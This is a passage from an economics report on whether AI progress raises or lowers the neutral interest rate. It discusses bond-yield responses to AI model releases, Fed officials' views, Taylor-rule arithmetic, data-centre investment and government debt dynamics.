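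The asset manager PIMCO reports a larger fall. It tracked the real interest rate that investors can lock in today for a five-year period starting in five years. Since January 2023 this rate had risen by about 100 basis points overall, but it had fallen by a total of about 100 basis points on 43 days when AI companies released models. Christensen and Rudebusch's figures imply that a similar rate fell by about 63 basis points, though this fall is not statistically significant. These rates include the term premium, which PIMCO estimates accounted for around half of the fall in long-term yields. The fall in r* would then be smaller than the fall in these rates.

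Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, seem to move bond yields in the opposite direction from closed models. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, studied 24 closed releases and 23 open ones. Long-term yields fell by about 10 basis points around the typical closed release and rose by about 10 around the typical open one. Across all 47 releases, the effect was roughly zero.

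This is a serious problem for the claim that AI progress lowers r*, because open and closed models use similar technology. Open models tend to be less capable, but Björkegren found that neither a model's performance nor its distance from the frontier meaningfully changed how yields responded. The direction in which the Metaculus forecast moved didn't matter either, contrary to Andrews and Farboodi's result. When Andrews and Farboodi added releases by Meta and DeepSeek, which mostly publish open models, yields still fell around good news, but the statistical evidence was weaker.

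### Why would yields fall?

In the simplest models, a fall in real yields means that investors expect slower growth or see less chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or the end of scarcity. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that, to explain the fall in yields, the average release would have had to lower expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points or the annual chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Across 30 releases, that adds up to about 1.5 points for growth or 2.9 points for the chance of an extreme outcome.

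Both totals are hard to believe. Chow and colleagues assumed growth of only 1.8% a year without transformative AI, so a fall of 1.5 points would leave almost no growth. Investors could have lowered their estimate of the annual chance of an extreme outcome by 2.9 points only if it was at least 2.9% in 2022, which amounts to a 45% chance over twenty years. Other news could have pushed these beliefs back up between releases, but then the releases would be weak evidence of the overall trend.

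Relative bond prices are further evidence against the extreme-outcome explanation. An ordinary Treasury bond and an inflation-protected one (TIPS) that mature on the same day would be equally useless after extinction, so a change in extinction risk alone should not affect their relative price. Andrews and Farboodi find that the relative price did change for long-maturity bonds.

Uncertainty about long-run growth does not explain the fall well either. Errors in a growth forecast compound over time, so this uncertainty should lower interest rates more at longer horizons. In the TIPS data, rates fell by about the same amount at horizons from ten to twenty years. This test does not cover workers' fears for their own jobs, which PIMCO considers a likely cause. But if those fears were widespread, people should be saving more, and Christensen and Rudebusch see no support for this in saving-rate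 data.

Inequality could explain why yields fell, even if growth doesn't slow. In Maresca's 2026 model, AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets, while the people whose saving determines the safe rate expect to be worse off. The rich savers in Caballero's model would also push yields down. But if the releases made shareholders richer, share prices should have risen around the release dates. Andrews and Farboodi find no clear change in the S&P 500 or in the shares of the chipmaker Nvidia, though share prices are so volatile that a modest rise could go undetected.

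Yields could also fall because AI makes government debt safer by raising expected growth in tax revenue. In that case, r* may not have changed. But the cost of insuring against a US government default showed no strong pattern around the releases, and yields on highly rated corporate bonds fell along with Treasury yields. Inequality and job insecurity are probably the most plausible of these explanations, mainly because the others fit the evidence worse.

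### Few events and slow news

Thirty releases are a small sample, and more than half of them were in 2025. Andrews and Farboodi's longer windows cover 61 trading days each, or 1,830 in total, but the whole period had only about 800 trading days, so a typical day falls into two or three windows. Their method can separate the effects of overlapping releases only by assuming that every release has the same effect. The result stays statistically significant if they leave out any one date, but not if they leave out some combinations of two or three.

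Even the release dates are uncertain, with Andrews and Farboodi dating Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 30 January 2025 and Christensen and Rudebusch dating it to 11 December 2024. Outside experts also get early access to some models, which could explain why yields often start falling two or three weeks before a release. Three-day windows miss any such early reaction, and windows long enough to include it also include more unrelated news about inflation, jobs and the Fed.

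Bond prices should respond only to surprises. If traders knew that model releases lowered yields, they would buy bonds beforehand, and yields would fall before the release instead. Yields can keep falling when models are released only if the releases repeatedly surprise investors in the same direction. This could happen if AI progress kept beating their expectations, but the need for repeated surprises is also a reason to suspect that the pattern is due to chance.

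Model releases are also only one kind of AI news. They show what AI can do, but investors may learn about data-centre spending from companies' earnings calls. That spending is one of the main reasons to expect a higher r*, so AI could be raising r* overall even if yields fall when new models come out.

Andrews and Farboodi's sample and Christensen and Rudebusch's both end before 2026, when long-term yields rose. A Reuters columnist noted that yields and AI-led share indices were rising together, and suggested that bond investors expected higher policy rates as AI investment boomed and estimates of r* rose.

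## What would a change in r* mean for monetary policy and government debt?

AI is currently adding more to demand than to supply. Companies are buying chips, electricity and construction work now, while any extra output from AI will come later and in an unknown amount. In November 2026, Fed Vice Chair Philip Jefferson said that the AI build-out was pushing inflation up and that productivity gains could bring it down only "in the future", but he gave no date (Schneider 2026, *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*). The Fed therefore has to set interest rates without knowing how far AI has already moved r*, or how far it will.

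### The cost of misjudging r*

Suppose Fed officials want to hold the real policy rate half a point above r* to bring inflation down. Their projections imply an r* of 1.2%, so they aim for a real rate of 1.7%. If r* is really 2.2%, that rate stimulates the economy instead of restraining it. If r* is really 0.2%, that rate is 1.5 points above r*, three times the gap they intended.

The Taylor rule, a common benchmark for monetary policy, shows how such mistakes affect inflation:

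*policy rate = natural rate + inflation + ½(inflation − 2%) + ½(output gap)*

The output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds the economy's potential. The table gives the rule's policy rate for three values of r* when the gap is zero. An inflation rate of 3.2% matches the core figure Warsh gave in September.

| r* | Policy rate with 3.2% inflation | Policy rate with 2% inflation |
|---|---|---|
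| 0.2% | 4.0% | 2.2% |
| 1.2% | 5.0% | 3.2% |
| 2.2% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

If AI brought inflation down from 3.2% to 2% and also raised r* from 1.2% to 2.2%, the Fed would cut its policy rate from 5% to 4.2% even though r* had risen. Lower inflation is therefore not evidence of a lower r*.

A central bank that followed this rule with an estimate of r* one point too low would end up with 4% inflation, because only at that level would the rule raise the real interest rate by the missing point. With an estimate one point too high, inflation would settle at zero. Central bankers would probably notice and correct the mistake before inflation reached either level, but only after it had moved.

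### Surprise productivity and expected productivity

The Chicago Fed's *The AI Revolution and Monetary Policy* (2026) uses a simple model to compare two productivity booms. In both, annual productivity growth is one percentage point higher for ten years, and the central bank follows a Taylor rule that adjusts for changes in r*.

In the first boom, the faster growth surprises people every year, so they never spend in anticipation of it and r* stays the same. Wages lag behind productivity, which lowers firms' costs and inflation, and the central bank cuts its policy rate by about 75 basis points. In the second boom, everyone knows from the start that the growth is coming. Households try to spend some of their future income early, which raises r*. The central bank raises its policy rate by about 50 basis points, even though inflation falls about as much as in the first boom.

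Because inflation and output behave almost identically in the two cases, the difference of 125 basis points must come almost entirely from r*, which is a strong response to one point of growth. If r* rose by only about half a point, as Chow and colleagues' estimated slope suggests, lower inflation would outweigh that rise and the policy rate would fall by about a quarter of a point. The case for keeping rates higher than inflation alone would suggest is therefore stronger than the case for raising them outright.

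In another simulation, the central bank ignores the rise in r* and waits for the economy to overheat. Inflation then rises instead of falling, and the bank eventually has to raise rates by more than if it had acted early.

Christopher Waller, a Fed governor, doubted that households would spend much of their expected wealth in advance. People change their spending habits slowly, and many cannot borrow against future income. The Chicago economists added both features to the model, with about a third of households spending everything they earn. The direction of the results did not change, even when that share was 99%. But this is mainly because the households who can save determine r* in this model, however few they are. The result does not show that expected wealth has a large effect on spending in practice.

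Chicago Fed president Austan Goolsbee compares the surprise boom to the mid-1990s, when Fed chairman Alan Greenspan inferred that productivity was accelerating before the data showed it and argued against raising rates. By the end of the decade the boom was well known, and the Fed raised rates six times in less than a year. The current boom looks more like the late 1990s. US productivity has grown by about 2.5% a year since 2023, compared with 1.1% before the pandemic, and in surveys economists, technology workers and the public all expect AI to add significantly to productivity growth over the next decade.

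The effect on inflation also depends on how long the gains take to arrive. Productivity starts rising at once in the Chicago model, whereas in the St. Louis Fed's *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?*, people learn that it will be much higher in a year. Output growth and inflation both rise at first in that second case, because people want to spend more before the economy can produce more. Reuters reported in May that Goolsbee thought an oil shock or other supply disruption would make this problem worse. Energy prices were rising again by October.

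### What Fed officials expect

Another Fed governor, Michael Barr, expected AI to raise r* by increasing business investment and reducing household saving (*What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, 2026). He had already raised his estimate of r* modestly in 2025 because of higher productivity, and he thought the AI boom was unlikely to be a reason to cut rates. But he noted that AI might only replace the fading gains from older technologies. Productivity growth would then stay near its historical trend, and the case for a higher r* would be weaker.

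Jefferson said in the same month that persistently faster productivity growth would probably raise the neutral rate, at least temporarily (The Star, *Fed sees AI lifting neutral interest rate*, 2026). Lisa Cook, also a governor, said in *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel* (Cook, 2026) that AI investment might already have lifted the neutral rate above its pre-pandemic level. She added that this could reverse once the productivity gains arrived, or if more income went to people who were already well off.

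Cook also warned that unemployment could become a less reliable guide to policy. If AI displaces workers faster than new jobs appear, unemployment may rise while the economy is running at full capacity. Cutting rates would then add to inflation without solving the problem. Barr pointed out that officials might struggle at the time to tell this kind of unemployment from the kind caused by an ordinary downturn.

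Warsh has been the most prominent optimist. In December 2025, before he became Fed chair, he called AI "the most productivity-enhancing wave of our lifetimes" (GlobeSt, *Trump's Fed Pick Faces Skepticism Over AI-Driven Growth*, 2026). He argued that it would let the economy grow without worsening inflation, which could allow the Fed to lower rates. By October 2026 he was describing the gains as a medium-term prospect and the transition as uncertain (EconoTimes, *Fed Chair Warsh Says AI Could Boost US Economic Productivity*, 2026). In November he spent more time on the risks, including widespread job losses and a fall in share prices if AI investments disappoint (Rugaber, *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*, 2026), and did not mention inflation.

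Warsh also said in November that growth could stay well above its long-run average if AI speeds up the generation of ideas. In standard theory, that is a reason to expect a higher r*. Jefferson had said a few days earlier that permanently faster productivity growth could raise interest rates even if inflation declined. Their views are compatible if Warsh is talking about inflation and the nominal policy rate, but his optimism about growth is not a good argument for a lower r*.

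St. Louis Fed president Alberto Musalem is optimistic about productivity but cautious about what it means for policy. In *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*, he says AI could, in theory, lower inflation and interest rates.

Most academic economists expected AI to have little effect on inflation or r*. In an early 2026 survey of 45 of them, 58% thought it would change inflation by 0.2% or less, according to GlobeSt. *Divergent*, by the asset manager Robeco, reported a February poll in which nearly 60% expected a negligible effect on r*.

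### Has AI affected the Fed's decisions?

The Fed left its policy rate at 3.75% to 4% in October after raising it in September. Cook and Cleveland Fed president Beth Hammack voted for another increase (Gioino 2026, *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented*). Warsh mentioned strong productivity growth and high-tech investment in his opening statement but did not name AI, and he singled out energy prices as a risk to inflation.

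The minutes of that meeting are more explicit. *'Anyone forecasting 2027 is forecasting data centers'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that many officials said the AI build-out was straining supply and raising the prices of technology goods. Several thought the pressure was spreading to other industries. "Almost all" expected that further rate increases would be appropriate, though the "vast majority" also cited high energy prices. AI is therefore only one of the reasons Fed officials give for their concern about inflation. In mid-November, traders saw about a 96% chance of a quarter-point increase at the meeting on 8 and 9 December.

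### How much do data centres raise rates today?

Horwich reports that the five largest investors in AI data centres spent $200 billion on capital projects in 2024, and that forecasters expect them to spend nearly $1 trillion in 2027. That would be almost a fifth of current US private investment. But Alisdair McKay, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, notes that total private investment has stayed roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018, mainly because housing investment has weakened.

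His colleague Cristina Arellano gives another reason to expect a modest effect. The technology sector makes up about 15% of US output but only 7% of consumption, and in standard models r* depends more on consumption growth. She still thinks AI is raising the natural rate in the short and medium run.

Flat total investment is weaker evidence against a higher r* than it appears, because high interest rates are one reason people are building fewer homes. If the Fed cut rates, housing investment would probably recover while data-centre spending continued, and total demand could then exceed what the economy can produce. A rise in r* could therefore show up as more data centres and fewer homes, with no rise in total investment. Weak housing investment offsets AI's upward pressure on r* only to the extent that it has causes other than high interest rates.

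Other figures suggest a larger effect on demand. Lichtenberg reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, estimated that AI investment accounted for about 65% of US growth over three quarters. Slok acknowledged that the true share was probably somewhat smaller, because companies import many of the chips and much of the equipment.

Data-centre investment also responds little to interest rates. Jerome Powell, Warsh's predecessor, said in October 2025 that it was not "particularly interest rate sensitive", according to a table compiled by Yardeni Research (2026). Paul Donovan of the bank UBS told clients that the Fed could offset AI demand only by pushing the parts of the economy that do respond, such as housing and small businesses, close to recession. If AI companies keep spending as rates rise, the Fed has to raise rates further to achieve the same reduction in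 total demand.

### Interest rates, growth and the debt ratio

Higher real rates also make government debt more expensive, but faster growth makes it easier to carry. The change in a country's debt as a share of GDP is roughly:

*change in debt ratio = (r − g) × debt ratio + primary deficit*

Here r is the average real interest rate that the government pays, and g is the growth rate of real GDP. The primary deficit is the deficit before interest payments, as a share of GDP. Like bond yields, r can change even if r* does not.

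The table shows what would happen to a country with debt of 100% of GDP, close to the US level, and a primary deficit of 2%.

| Scenario | r | g | Yearly change in debt, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect from AI | 2% | 2% | +2.0 |
| Growth rises more than the interest rate | 2.5% | 3% | +1.5 |
| Growth rises less than the interest rate | 3.5% | 3% | +2.5 |
| Growth rises and the interest rate falls | 1.5% | 3% | +0.5 |
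| The interest rate rises without extra growth | 3% | 2% | +3.0 |

Debt keeps rising in every row. Holding the debt-to-GDP ratio at 100% without reducing the primary deficit would require growth to exceed the interest rate by two points. An extra point of growth would therefore help, but it would stabilize the ratio only if the interest rate also fell by a point.

Explosive growth would not necessarily solve the problem either. If σ is 1 and GDP grows as fast as consumption per person, the Ramsey rule puts r above g at any growth rate, so a government that had to refinance all its debt at the new rate would gain nothing from 30% growth. If σ is 2, the real rate at 30% growth would be only 16%, and debt would fall from 100% of GDP to about 91% in a year, even with the primary deficit. Fear of extinction would be worse for the public finances than either case, because it would raise r without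 raising g.

Investors may be counting on AI to improve the public finances. PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?* suggests that AI could lower the neutral rate partly by improving fiscal expectations. It cites *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, an April 2026 essay by Hanno Lustig, Howard Kung and James Paron. If investors are accepting low yields because they expect AI to bring in more tax revenue, disappointing growth would leave the government with less revenue than expected and lead investors to demand higher yields.

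### If rates rise before growth does

If expectations of AI raise interest rates years before growth picks up, the cost to a government depends on how quickly it has to refinance its debt.

Suppose a government with debt of 100% of GDP replaces a fifth of its bonds each year, and yields rise by one percentage point today. The extra interest rises from 0.2% of GDP in the first year to 1% in the fifth, and totals about 3% over the five years. If growth picks up by a point only in the sixth year, it will offset the higher rate from then on, but the government will still have the extra debt from the first five years.

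If growth picked up immediately, slow refinancing would help instead. GDP would grow faster while the government still paid the old interest rate on most of its debt, and after five years debt would be about two percentage points of GDP lower than without the boom.

A government could protect itself against AI raising interest rates by selling more long-term bonds now. But it would have to pay the term premium on them, and it is as uncertain as everyone else about the direction of r*. If AI lowered rates instead, it would keep paying the higher rates until the bonds matured.

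### Taxes and spending

The primary deficit would also change, and this could matter more than r − g. Suppose the government in the table collects 20% of GDP in taxes and spends 22% before interest. If AI raises GDP growth from 2% to 3% but spending keeps growing at 2%, spending will fall to about 20% of GDP after ten years and the primary deficit will disappear. But some spending would probably grow with the economy, because governments have to compete with private employers for staff and many public pensions rise with wages.

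AI could also shrink tax revenue as a share of GDP by moving income from workers to the owners of capital, because many governments tax wages more heavily than capital income. In the United States, for example, payroll taxes apply only to earnings from work, and shareholders generally pay no tax on a rise in share prices until they sell.

Suppose workers receive two-thirds of income and pay 25% of it in tax, while owners of capital receive the rest and pay 10%. The government then collects 20% of GDP. If the owners' share rises from a third to a half, revenue falls to 17.5% of GDP and the primary deficit rises from 2% to 4.5%. This 2.5-point loss would far outweigh the half-point improvement from growth rising more than the interest rate. A government could avoid the loss by taxing capital more, though higher taxes might discourage some of the investment or drive it abroad.

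Lost jobs would add to the cost because the government would pay more in unemployment benefits. The growth shown in the table could therefore shrink or widen the primary deficit, depending on who receives the extra income and how the government taxes it.

### Countries without an AI boom

Savers can lend abroad, so an investment boom in the United States can raise interest rates elsewhere. If American bonds pay more, a pension fund in Lisbon will want a higher yield on Portuguese bonds too, unless it expects the dollar to fall. Portugal would then pay more interest on its debt whether or not AI had made its own economy more productive.

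The last row of the table shows this case, in which debt rises by three points of GDP a year instead of two. The same rise in rates would cost a country with debt of 50% of GDP only half a point of GDP a year, while one with debt of 150% would lose 1.5 points. Countries that supply chips or data-centre equipment would get some extra growth in return.

Higher world rates would also complicate monetary policy in these countries. If a central bank kept rates low to support a weak economy, savers might move their money abroad and the currency might fall. This would help exporters but make imports more expensive and add to inflation.
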